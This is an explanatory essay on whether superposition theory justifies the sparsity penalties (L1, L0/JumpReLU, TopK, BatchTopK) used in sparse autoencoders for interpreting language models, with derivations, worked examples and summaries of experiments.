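# Sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders and whether superposition theory dictates any of them

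## What superposition theory claims and what a sparse autoencoder leaves to be chosen

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network produces its answers by studying its internals. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. Reading this vector one entry at a time mostly fails, because single entries (neurons) respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

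Superposition is the best-known explanation of why a single neuron takes part in many features, meaning properties of the input such as "this passage is in French". On this account, a network represents features as directions in the space of activation vectors, and it represents more features than the space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Something has to keep the number of directions in each sum small, and researchers have several ways of doing that. It is not obvious whether superposition theory implies one of these ways, or whether researchers adopted each of them because it trained well and scored well.

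### The toy model

The theory in its usual form comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so they built a miniature case in which they did know them. Take n feature values, x₁ to xₙ. Each one is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the n values into an activation vector h with only m entries, where m is smaller than n, and the same matrix, transposed, reads them back:

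h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here b is a list of constant offsets, or biases, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² small. The weight Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, is larger for features that matter more to a task.

With five features and two dimensions, how many features the model keeps depends on how rare they are. If every feature is active on most inputs, the trained model gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the model keeps four, arranged in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

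Without the ReLU none of this happens, and the reason is visible in the loss. For the linear version of the model, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum falls as the model represents more features. The right-hand sum measures interference, which occurs when two directions are not at right angles, so that one active feature produces a false reading on the other. In a linear model, interference always raises the loss by at least as much as representing an extra feature lowers it. The ReLU changes this balance because it sets negative false readings to zero without adding to the loss, and a small negative bias removes small positive ones too. This works best when only one feature is active, and inputs with one active feature dominate the loss as S approaches 1.

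The smallest example of superposition stores two features in a single number. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses features that are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and stores them as h = x₁ − x₂. Reading back ReLU(h) for the first and ReLU(−h) for the second is correct unless both features are active, when they cancel and the model misses both. The expected error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always guessing zero for the second gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.05, the two errors are 0.005 and 0.05. A linear readout of h can account for at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

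The original evidence was trained models and some calculations for very small cases. Proofs for the general case are recent and partial. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved upper and lower bounds on how much the toy model can reduce its error. If the activation function is an odd power, tʳ, non-overlapping directions reduce the error by an amount of order pm, where p = 1 − S. Overlapping directions can reduce it by an amount of order pmʳ once features are very rare. The proof applies only to inputs symmetric around zero and a model without biases, so it does not cover the ReLU.

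### What the theory commits its holders to

Superposition theory makes three claims. The first is that an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is how strongly feature i is present. The second is that there are more features than the vector has dimensions, and the third is that only a few features are active on any one input.

The theory depends mostly on its claim that features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension. But features also have to be recoverable from the sum of their directions. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other are spread as far apart as possible, yet they add up to zero. As Shi and colleagues note, an input with all three features equally active then has the same representation as an input with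 none, so no decoder can tell them apart.

How few is few? Here Elhage and colleagues borrow a result from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a small number of linear measurements. In various settings one can recover n values of which at most k are non-zero from m measurements if and only if

m = Ω(k log(n/k))

where Ω means "at least some constant times". The logarithm has a simple reading. To say which k of n features are active takes roughly k log(n/k) bits, and the measurements have to carry that information somehow. In the toy model k is roughly (1 − S)n, so the requirement becomes m = Ω(−n(1 − S) log(1 − S)). Take 10,000 features and ignore the unknown constant. If 1% are active at a time, the formula gives about 460 dimensions; if 0.1% are active, it gives about 69. So the bound caps the amount of superposition,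 and the cap rises steeply as features become rarer.

For choosing a sparsity rule, it matters that this bound counts active features regardless of their size, and that it describes what some recovery method could achieve, not necessarily what a given method does achieve. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, a single fixed linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as k², while methods that search for a sparse solution for each input can work with a width on the order of k log(n/k), provided the feature directions are suitable.

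The toy model also contains details that the theory does not need. Elhage and colleagues call the even spread of active values between 0 and 1 arbitrary, and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would have been natural too. Others have changed such details freely. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) drops the differences in importance and lets active values range from 0 to 2, to separate partial superposition, where a model still leaves out some features, from full superposition, where it represents all of them. The number of active features is another such detail. In the original set-up, features switch on independently, so this number varies between inputs. With 400 features, each active one time in twenty, the average is 20, and inputs with 15 or 25 are common.

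It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition itself probably does, but were much less sure about the polygons.

### From the theory to dictionary learning

One response to superposition is to train networks that do not store their features that way. Elhage and colleagues report that this is easy to do in their toy model by adding λ‖h‖₁ to the loss. This term is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the activation vector's entries. Unlike the L1 penalty in a sparse autoencoder, this L1 penalty acts on the network's own activations while the network is being trained, and its purpose is to prevent superposition.

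The other response is to leave the network unchanged and find the feature directions afterwards. Elhage and colleagues call sparse coding, also known as dictionary learning, "probably the most natural mathematical formulation" of this task. In a footnote, they represent the activation vectors for many inputs as the rows of a matrix H. If there are n features, the problem is to find a matrix A with n columns and a matrix B with n rows such that AB = H and A is sparse. The rows of B are the feature directions, and each row of A shows which features are active on one input and how strongly.

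The only condition on A is that it be sparse. The footnote gives no penalty, no limit on the number of non-zero entries per row and no assumption about their size. The related-work section lists several families of algorithms, from early work in neuroscience to autoencoders, but gives no theoretical reason to prefer one.

A year later, Bricken and colleagues turned the theory into a working method for a language model. They argue that superposition implies more directions than neurons, so the decomposition should have more directions than neurons too. Sparsity makes superposition possible, so the weights in the decomposition should be sparse. They therefore want a decomposition that is "sparse and overcomplete", and each step to this point relies on the theory. For the loss function, they use mean squared error plus an L1 penalty "to encourage sparsity", though many other choices would also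 encourage it. They considered stronger dictionary-learning algorithms but set them aside, partly because such algorithms might find features that the network cannot access.

### The autoencoder and its four rules

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix E, adds a bias, and gets one number for each of its hidden units. These units are the latents, and the numbers are their pre-activations, u. A function σ then sets most of them to zero. The resulting list z is the code, and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector from it:

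u = Eh + b

z = σ(u)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is a direction in activation space that belongs to one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. The hope is that each latent matches one feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λP(z)

where P is a penalty on codes that are not sparse and the sparsity coefficient λ sets its weight against the reconstruction error.

Reconstruction alone does not produce sparsity, so something else has to. With two latents per dimension, one for the positive and one for the negative part of each entry, an autoencoder could rebuild every activation vector perfectly, but a researcher would learn nothing new from it. The researcher also chooses the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, and these sizes are not counts of features.

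Two common measures of a code's sparsity are L0, the number of non-zero latents, and L1, the sum of their absolute values. The code (3.0, 1.2, 0) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 4.2. Halving every entry halves the L1 but doesn't change the L0.

With the **L1 penalty**, σ is a ReLU and P(z) = Σ|zᵢ|. Bricken and colleagues used this rule. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) explains that, without a side condition, training could lower the penalty and change nothing else by making all latents tiny and the dictionary directions correspondingly long. Fixing the length of each direction at 1 prevents this. The penalty also makes active latents too small, an effect known as shrinkage.

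**TopK.** Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the sparsity penalty and built the limit into the function:

z = TopK(u), which keeps the k largest pre-activations of each input and sets the rest to zero.

The researcher chooses k directly. The loss still includes an extra term, but it is meant to revive dead latents, those that have stopped activating on any input.

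**JumpReLU with an L0 penalty.** Here every latent has its own threshold θᵢ:

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise, with P(z) = ‖z‖₀, the L0 of the code.

The thresholds are learned during training. Because L0 changes in whole-number steps, it has no gradient that ordinary gradient descent can use, so training relies on an approximate one. Researchers control sparsity only through λ, so they need some trial and error to reach a particular average L0.

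**BatchTopK.** Bussmann and colleagues moved the TopK limit from the single input to the batch, the group of inputs that the autoencoder processes together in one training step. For a batch of B inputs,

Z = BatchTopK(U), which keeps the B × k largest pre-activations in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero.

So k becomes an average, and one input may use more latents than another. After training, the code for a sentence should not depend on which other sentences are in the batch, so BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold. Bussmann and colleagues set this threshold by recording the smallest value that survives in each of several batches and averaging these values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the result as a JumpReLU with one global threshold.

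### One batch under each rule

Suppose an autoencoder has three latents, and a batch consists of two inputs with pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.3, 0.1). For simplicity, assume that the three dictionary directions have length 1 and lie at right angles, and that the unchanged pre-activations would rebuild each input exactly. The squared error is then the sum of the squared changes to the pre-activations.

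Under the L1 rule, the best value of a latent minimises (u − z)² + λz, which gives z = u − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the rule subtracts 0.5 from every value before setting negative results to zero. A real encoder has no separate subtraction step, because training builds the subtraction into the weights and biases. The same λ gives the L0 penalty a threshold of 1, because dropping a value u adds u² to the error and removes a penalty of λ.

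| Rule | First input | Second input | Active latents | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, subtracting 0.5 | (2.5, 0.7, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0) | 2 and 1 | 1.01 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | (3.0, 1.2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1.07 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (3.0, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1.70 |
| BatchTopK, average of 1 | (3.0, 1.2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1.07 |

TopK and BatchTopK both keep two values in total. TopK must keep one per input, so it drops a 1.2 from the first input and keeps a 0.9 from the second. BatchTopK can take both from the first input, which gives it the lower error but leaves the second input with an empty code.

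JumpReLU and BatchTopK give the same result on this batch but would differ on some others. If the second input instead had pre-activations (4.0, 3.5, 0.1), BatchTopK would keep the 4.0 and the 3.5 during training and set the first input's 3.0 to zero, even though the first input hasn't changed. JumpReLU would still keep the 3.0.

The right code for the original second input depends on what produced the 0.9. It may have been a weakly present feature, in which case TopK's code is right. It could also have been interference, since under superposition an active feature produces small readings along neighbouring directions, and then the empty code is better. The toy model doesn't settle this, because its active values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Faint features are therefore as common as strong ones, and there is no natural gap at which to put a threshold.

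### Dictating, permitting and ruling out

"Superposition motivates sparse autoencoders" can mean several things, so a claim that the theory justifies a particular rule has to be more specific. A theory dictates a rule if its assumptions are consistent with only that rule, permits it if they are consistent with that rule and others, and excludes it if they conflict with it.

The theory does rule some things out. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data, returns at most as many directions as the data has dimensions, so it cannot give every feature its own direction if features outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues turn to larger dictionaries for this reason. An autoencoder that leaves most of its latents active on every input would also conflict with the theory, if the latents are supposed to match the features.

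The result of applying the test to the four sparsity rules depends on what counts as an assumption of the theory. The theory assumes that features are linear directions, that there are more features than dimensions, and that few features are active at once. Only the toy model also assumes that active values are evenly spread and that features are independent. Adding another assumption, such as an exponential distribution of active values, may well make it possible to derive a specific penalty. That penalty would follow from the theory and the added assumption together, and the added assumption would need its own evidence.

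## The case that sparse coding supplies the L1 penalty

Sparse coding is older than superposition theory, and its literature contains two derivations of the L1 penalty. In the first, L1 is a computationally tractable substitute for counting active latents. In the second, it follows from a statistical assumption about how strongly features are present. Elhage and colleagues described the search for features in superposition as a sparse coding problem, so a researcher who agrees with them could reasonably adopt that field's standard penalty too.

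### L1 as a substitute for counting

Take the dictionary D as known, and suppose that an activation vector h is exactly Dz for some code z with few non-zero entries. Because D has more directions than h has entries, infinitely many other codes also rebuild h. The obvious way to choose is to ask for the fewest active latents:

minimise ‖z‖₀ subject to Dz = h

Finding the sparsest set of latents that reconstructs an activation is very hard. If ten of 2,048 latents are active, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁶ possible active sets. Allowing some reconstruction error doesn't make the problem easier. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, note that it is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time.

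Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, replaced the count with the sum of absolute values:

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = h

The new problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Linear programming can solve it, though the programmes get large. A signal of 8,192 numbers led to a programme of size 8,192 by 212,992.

A small example shows why L1 favours sparse codes. Let the dictionary contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and let h = (1, 1). The code (0, 0, 1.41) rebuilds h with one latent and has an L1 of 1.41. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) also rebuild h, but their L1s are 2 and 1.71. Minimising L1 therefore selects the one-latent code, while minimising the sum of squares would select the last code, which uses all three latents. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a realistic dictionary, where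 least squares spread a signal made of a single element over many elements.

L1 provably gives the same answer as counting if the directions are close enough to right angles. Let every direction have length 1, and let the coherence μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. If z rebuilds h and has k non-zero entries, with

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then z is the only code with the smallest L1 and also the only code with the smallest L0.

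In the proof, any other code that rebuilds h has the form z + v, where Dv = 0. Taking the dot product of Dv with direction dᵢ gives vᵢ = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ)vⱼ, so |vᵢ| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|), or |vᵢ| ≤ μ‖v‖₁/(1 + μ). The k active positions of z therefore hold at most a share kμ/(1 + μ) of ‖v‖₁, which the condition keeps below half. Adding v can lower the L1 only at those positions, and it adds its full size everywhere else because z is zero there, so the total rises. No other code that rebuilds h can have k or fewer active entries, because it would satisfy the same condition and would also have to be the only minimiser of L1.

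The condition is strict. In the example with three directions, the coherence μ is 0.71, so the guarantee covers only one active latent. If the network had built h = (1, 1) from the first two directions, minimizing L1 would wrongly select the third, and so would minimizing the number of active latents. The pentagon from the toy model has a coherence of 0.81, which also allows only one active feature. Even the best possible arrangement of 2,048 directions in 512 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.038, which allows at most 13. Random directions have a coherence of around 0.22, which allows two.

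These are worst-case limits, however. In the mid-2000s, David Donoho, and separately Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao, proved much more generous results. Candès and Tao's condition requires D to roughly preserve the length of sparse codes:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most a set number of non-zero entries. If δ is small enough, minimising L1 recovers every code with k active entries. Suitably random dictionaries meet this condition with high probability once the number of dimensions is on the order of k log(n/k). This is the compressed-sensing bound that Elhage and colleagues borrowed, so L1 minimisation is a practical method that reaches it, up to a constant. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, use the bound to argue that sparse coding can recover features from superposition.

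The goal in this derivation is to minimize the number of active latents, and L1 is only a way to do that with little computation.

### L1 as an assumption about feature strengths

The other derivation starts from probability. Suppose that h = Dz + ε, where the entries of ε are independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². Suppose also that each latent value independently follows a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|zᵢ|/b). This density has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given h is proportional to

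exp(−‖h − Dz‖²/2σ²) · exp(−Σ|zᵢ|/b)

The MAP estimate is the code that makes this as large as possible. Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by 2σ² turns the task into minimising

‖h − Dz‖² + (2σ²/b) Σ|zᵢ|

This is the L1 loss with λ = 2σ²/b, so the sparsity coefficient should be larger when the data are noisier and smaller when features are typically stronger. For latents that cannot be negative, an exponential distribution replaces the Laplace distribution and gives the same penalty.

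Sparse coding began with a broader class of priors than the Laplace. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed it in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied the case that matters for superposition, in which the code has more elements than the input has dimensions. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* describes their algorithm as minimising squared error plus λΣS(aᵢ), where aᵢ are the code's values and S is a cost function. The values should have a distribution with a single peak at zero and heavy tails, a condition that both S(a) = |a| and S(a) = log(1 + a²) satisfy. Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997), in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, specifically used a Laplace prior and showed that it leads to codes that are sparse and depend nonlinearly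 on the data.

### How the argument reached language models

Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) was the first attempt to apply this argument to superposition. The researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, reasoned that superposition requires sparse features and that sparse coding can find them. They chose an autoencoder with an L1 penalty because it was among the simplest and most scalable methods. They cited a textbook proof about L1 minimisation as theoretical support, but said it had not been obvious to them beforehand that the autoencoder would find the true features.

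They tested this on artificial data with 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions. On average, five features were active at a time, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. They measured success by the cosine between each true direction and the most similar learned direction, averaged over the true features. The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely for values of λ from about 0.03 to 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary also did well.

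Neither derivation fully explains this success. For random directions of this kind, the coherence condition would cover about two active features, not five. The strengths were not exponentially distributed, so the Laplace prior was wrong for the data. L1 evidently works in some cases where its standard justifications don't apply.

The results on a real model were less clear. When Conjecture trained dictionaries of different sizes on a language model with 31 million parameters, the average similarity between them never rose above about 0.4, though it should have been much closer to 1 if they had found the same underlying features. The researchers suspected that their dictionaries were too small or their data too noisy. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues then applied the L1 autoencoder to the Pythia language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*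 (2023), and appealed to the same kind of proof.

### What the derivations assume

The recovery guarantees assume a known dictionary, but for a language model the dictionary is what the researcher wants to find. Klindt and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and turn to sparse coding, which alternates between finding the best codes for the current dictionary and finding the best dictionary for the current codes. They describe the first step as non-convex and NP-hard, which is true of the L0 problem, but with an L1 penalty and a fixed dictionary the step is convex. When the dictionary and the codes are both unknown, the problem is no longer convex, and the proofs about L1 with a known dictionary do not apply.

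The guarantees also assume that a solver searches for the best code for each input. A sparse autoencoder instead computes every code with one matrix multiplication, a bias and a ReLU. Lewicki and Sejnowski's result suggests a difficulty, because the best code under a Laplace prior depends on the data in a way that a single simple formula may not capture. The loss function is the same, but a sparse autoencoder minimises it only over the codes that one fixed encoder can produce, rather than over all possible codes.

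The probabilistic derivation has a different weakness. A Laplace distribution is continuous, so it gives zero probability to a value of exactly zero, whereas superposition theory holds that most features are exactly zero on most inputs. The MAP estimate does contain exact zeros, but they arise because the optimum can lie at the sharp corner of |z| at zero, not from any prior probability that features are absent.

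If the 10,000 feature values for one input followed a Laplace distribution, the largest 1% would account for only about 16% of the sum of squares, whereas they account for all of it if only 1% of features are active and the rest are zero. One can still use the Laplace prior as a convenient approximation, but then it does not come from superposition theory, which implies a prior with a large probability at exactly zero.

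### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also gives wrong values for latents that it correctly keeps active. Consider one latent whose true value is x, and write the loss with a factor of ½ to keep the algebra simple:

½(x − z)² + λz, for z ≥ 0

The derivative with respect to z is z − x + λ. If x is larger than λ, the derivative is zero at z = x − λ. Otherwise the loss rises from the start, and the best choice is z = 0. So

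z = max(x − λ, 0)

This operation is called soft thresholding. With λ = 0.3, a true value of 0.8 becomes 0.5. The loss there is 0.195, whereas reporting the correct 0.8 would cost 0.24. (Without the factor of ½, as in the earlier example with one batch, the rule subtracts λ/2.)

The penalty shrinks every value that remains nonzero by the same amount, so weak activations lose the largest fraction of their size. A value of 0.8 loses 38%, while a value of 8 loses 4%. How often the feature is active does not affect this calculation.

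Shrinkage is a bias only if the Laplace prior is wrong. If the prior is true, large values are rarer than small ones, and 0.5 is the most probable value behind a noisy reading of 0.8. Shrinkage appears when the loss allows some reconstruction error in exchange for a lower L1 norm, as it does in sparse autoencoder training. It does not occur in Chen and colleagues' original problem, where the code has to reconstruct the signal exactly.

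### The length of the directions

The L1 penalty also needs a side condition, because an autoencoder could otherwise lower it by making its latents tiny and its decoder directions long. Bricken and colleagues and Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. Another repair leaves the lengths free but multiplies each latent by the length of its direction in the penalty:

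P(z) = Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Dividing zᵢ by 10 and multiplying dᵢ by 10 now leaves the penalty on the latent unchanged, because that penalty equals the length of the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction.

This solves the training problem but adds an assumption that is not part of superposition theory. With a single λ for all latents, the penalty shrinks weakly represented features by a larger fraction than strongly represented ones. In the probabilistic derivation, using a single λ amounts to assuming that all features have the same typical strength b. Penalizing the number of active latents avoids the rescaling problem.

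### How large the shrinkage is

Early sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations so poorly that substituting the reconstructions harmed the language model's performance. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) cites a result from Cunningham and colleagues, who replaced the activation vectors in one layer of Pythia-70m with reconstructions. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Wright and Sharkey wanted to know how much of such damage comes from shrinkage.

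Their loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions d and weights the L1 by a constant c, so they calculated for a single feature that an active latent should be too small by cd/2. They then trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m. With c = 0.002 and d = 512, the formula predicts a shrinkage of about 0.51 per active latent. The reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activation vectors in the first five layers, and 99.5% in the sixth.

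That ratio overstates shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that an imperfect autoencoder's reconstructions are shorter than the input even when they are unbiased, because they lack the part of the input it failed to capture. If the error is 20% of the input's squared length, an unbiased reconstruction is about 89% as long as the input.

Wright and Sharkey's repair gives a better estimate of how much shrinkage matters. They froze the encoder, so that the same latents stayed active, gave each latent an adjustable scale, and trained the scales and the decoder without the sparsity penalty. The reconstructions in the first five layers became 7% to 10% longer. Averaged over the layers, squared error fell by 8.8%, and the increase in perplexity caused by the autoencoder fell by 24%. Training only the scales reduced squared error by 6.0% and the perplexity increase by 15.6%. Shrinkage therefore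 caused some of the error and the perplexity increase, but most of both had other causes.

Wright and Sharkey's data also partly support the constant subtraction. Weaker latents needed larger scale factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of the latent's strength. This correlation nearly vanished when they looked at the amount added instead of the factor, as it should if every latent loses the same amount. But more frequently active latents also needed larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79. The calculation for one feature predicted no such relationship, so interactions between latents must also affect shrinkage.

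Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed a measure that separates shrinkage from other errors. They look for the number γ that minimises the average of ‖ĥ/γ − h‖², which works out as

γ = E[‖ĥ‖²] / E[ĥ·h]

where E is the average over inputs. A value of 1 means that no overall rescaling would improve the reconstructions, and a value below 1 means that they are too small. In the example with one latent, where 0.8 became 0.5, γ is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. On a language model with one layer and on Pythia-2.8B, L1 autoencoders had values below 1. On the one-layer model, γ fell further as λ rose. The paper's own Gated autoencoder, which decides whether a latent is active separately from how large it is, had values close to 1.

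Gao and colleagues tested individual latents instead of whole reconstructions. They ran the encoder, recorded which latents were active, held the decoder fixed, and searched for the non-negative values of those latents that minimised the squared error. For L1 autoencoders, the best values were larger on average than the encoder's values. For TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty, the best values were closer to the encoder's and not systematically higher or lower. This comparison links the bias to the penalty more directly than the length of the reconstructions does.

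### Right latents, wrong sizes

A defender of L1 can accept all of these measurements and argue that the penalty is meant to identify which features are present, and that their sizes can be corrected afterwards. Statisticians have long used L1 this way in regression, selecting variables with the penalty and then refitting the selected ones without it.

One mathematical argument for the L1 penalty is that it can select the right latents even though it shrinks their values. Suppose that only feature 1 is present, with a value of 0.8, and that a second direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the first. An L1 solver with λ = 0.3 sets latent 1 to 0.5, which leaves 0.3 of the first direction unexplained. Latent 2 could account for some of that remainder, but its overlap with it is only 0.15, which is less than λ, so latent 2 stays at zero. With larger active sets, the solver still activates no latent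 outside the true set if the input has no noise and satisfies the coherence condition, though it may drop weak ones.

An encoder that computes the code in one pass has no such protection. If its weights are the dictionary directions, it computes 0.8 for latent 1 and 0.4 for latent 2. After subtracting 0.3 from both, it outputs 0.5 and a false activation of 0.1. Training can find better weights, but it cannot remove every overlap when there are more latents than dimensions. Raising the bias enough to zero latent 2 here would also zero it on some inputs where feature 2 is weakly present.

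The experiments give the defence mixed support. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of L1 autoencoders and trained only a correction to the activation sizes. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to Gated autoencoders. Gao and colleagues refitted the activation values, which also closed only part of the gap to TopK. If L1 had chosen the right latents and directions and got only the sizes wrong, these corrections should have closed most of both gaps.

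Another test by Rajamanoharan and colleagues is more favorable to L1. To compare the dictionaries alone, they discarded the encoders and used an iterative search to find a sparse code for each input. The best L1 dictionary then did about as well as the best Gated one, although its autoencoder had used about 99 active latents per input, compared with about 20 for the Gated one. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak L1 penalty and imposing a limit or a threshold afterwards was sometimes better than reaching the same sparsity with a strong penalty.

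A weak L1 penalty can thus produce a dictionary that reconstructs well, while a strong one seems to worsen the selection of active latents and the dictionary directions. Part of the classical argument carries over to the Gated autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still consider an L1 penalty necessary for sparsity, but they apply it only to the part of the encoder that determines which latents are active.

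## The case that superposition theory supplies a penalty on the number of active latents

The L1 penalty began as a substitute for counting active latents, and the Laplace prior it corresponds to gives zero probability to a feature being exactly absent. Penalising the count itself, L0, would solve both problems. One argument for doing so is that a single step of a standard sparse coding algorithm gives the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. Another is that applying Bayes' rule to the toy model's data-generating process gives an L0 penalty.

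### One step of an algorithm as an encoder

The argument from the algorithm comes from Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*. They start with the sparse-coding problem for a given dictionary D and decoder bias c:

minimise ½‖h − Dz − c‖² + λR(z)

where R is any penalty that favours sparse codes. The proximal gradient method solves problems of this form by repeating two moves. It takes a gradient step that reduces the reconstruction error and ignores the penalty. Then it corrects the result, u, with the proximal operator of the penalty:

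prox(u) = the z that minimises ½‖z − u‖² + λR(z)

The operator returns a point that is near u but has a low penalty. If the method starts from z = 0 and takes a gradient step of size 1, the step leads to Dᵀ(h − c), so the code after one round is

z = prox(Dᵀh − Dᵀc)

This is a matrix multiplication, a constant offset, and a function that makes the result sparse. One round gives only a rough solution, so Zhu and colleagues improve it through training, replacing Dᵀ with a free matrix E and −Dᵀc with a free bias b. The code is then prox(Eh + b), which is the usual encoder with the proximal operator as its sparsity rule.

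### From a penalty to a threshold

Now let R be the number of active latents, and allow only non-negative codes. The squared distance and the count are both sums over latents, so each latent can have its own small minimisation. For a latent with pre-activation u, the cost is

½(z − u)² + λ if z > 0, and ½u² if z = 0

Among positive values of z, the penalty is always λ, so only the squared term matters. If u is positive, the best positive choice is z = u, which costs λ. Setting z = 0 costs ½u². The latent should therefore stay active when ½u² > λ, which means

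z = u if u > √(2λ), and 0 otherwise

If u is negative, z = 0 always minimizes the loss. This operation is hard thresholding, the same function as a JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ). (Without the factor of ½ on the error, the threshold is √λ.) A latent that passes the threshold keeps its full value, with no shrinkage, because the penalty is the same for every nonzero value.

With L1 as the penalty, the same procedure gives soft thresholding, max(u − λ, 0), which is a shifted ReLU. It gives TopK if R is zero for codes with at most k active latents and infinite for all others. Leaving out a latent with a positive pre-activation u adds ½u² to the objective, so the permitted code with the lowest objective keeps the latents with the k largest pre-activations.

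All three rules have the same form, but the derivation gives no reason to prefer one, because it only turns a penalty the researcher has already chosen into an activation function.

Zhu and colleagues' derivation also came more than a year after TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, which both date from the middle of 2024. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced the JumpReLU version, used an L0 penalty to avoid the known limitations of L1. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the preprint of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper, made an even earlier, more informal argument for a jump. It considers how an activation vector projects onto one direction when a feature is present and when it is absent. A ReLU uses the same number as the threshold for firing and as the point from which it measures strength, while a jump allows the two numbers to differ. In the paper's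 example, a ReLU threshold of 0 gives accurate strengths but makes the latent fire half the time when the feature is absent. Raising the threshold to 1 prevents most of these errors but distorts the strengths.

Zhu and colleagues also use their framework to explain why TopK and JumpReLU outperform the plain ReLU. They argue that the plain ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty whose weight has shrunk to zero, so it hardly encourages sparsity. But researchers train L1 autoencoders with a weight well above zero, and Zhu and colleagues note that the learned biases can supply the missing shift. Shrinkage and the choice of latents, discussed earlier, explain the difference better.

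### L0 from the toy model's own data

Choosing a penalty requires an assumption about how the features are distributed, and the toy model provides one. Each feature is active with probability π, which is 1 − S in the toy model's notation. An active feature's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an inactive feature's value is zero. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior, where the spike is the probability at exactly zero and the slab is the uniform density between 0 and 1.

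The toy model has no noise, so the derivation has to add some. Suppose that a pre-activation u is the true value of the feature plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and dropping a constant that both cases share, gives

- for z = 0: (1 − π) exp(−u²/2σ²)
- for z between 0 and 1: π exp(−(u − z)²/2σ²), which is largest at z = u, where it equals π

The MAP estimate is therefore u when π is the larger of the two, and taking logarithms gives

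u² > 2σ² log((1 − π)/π)

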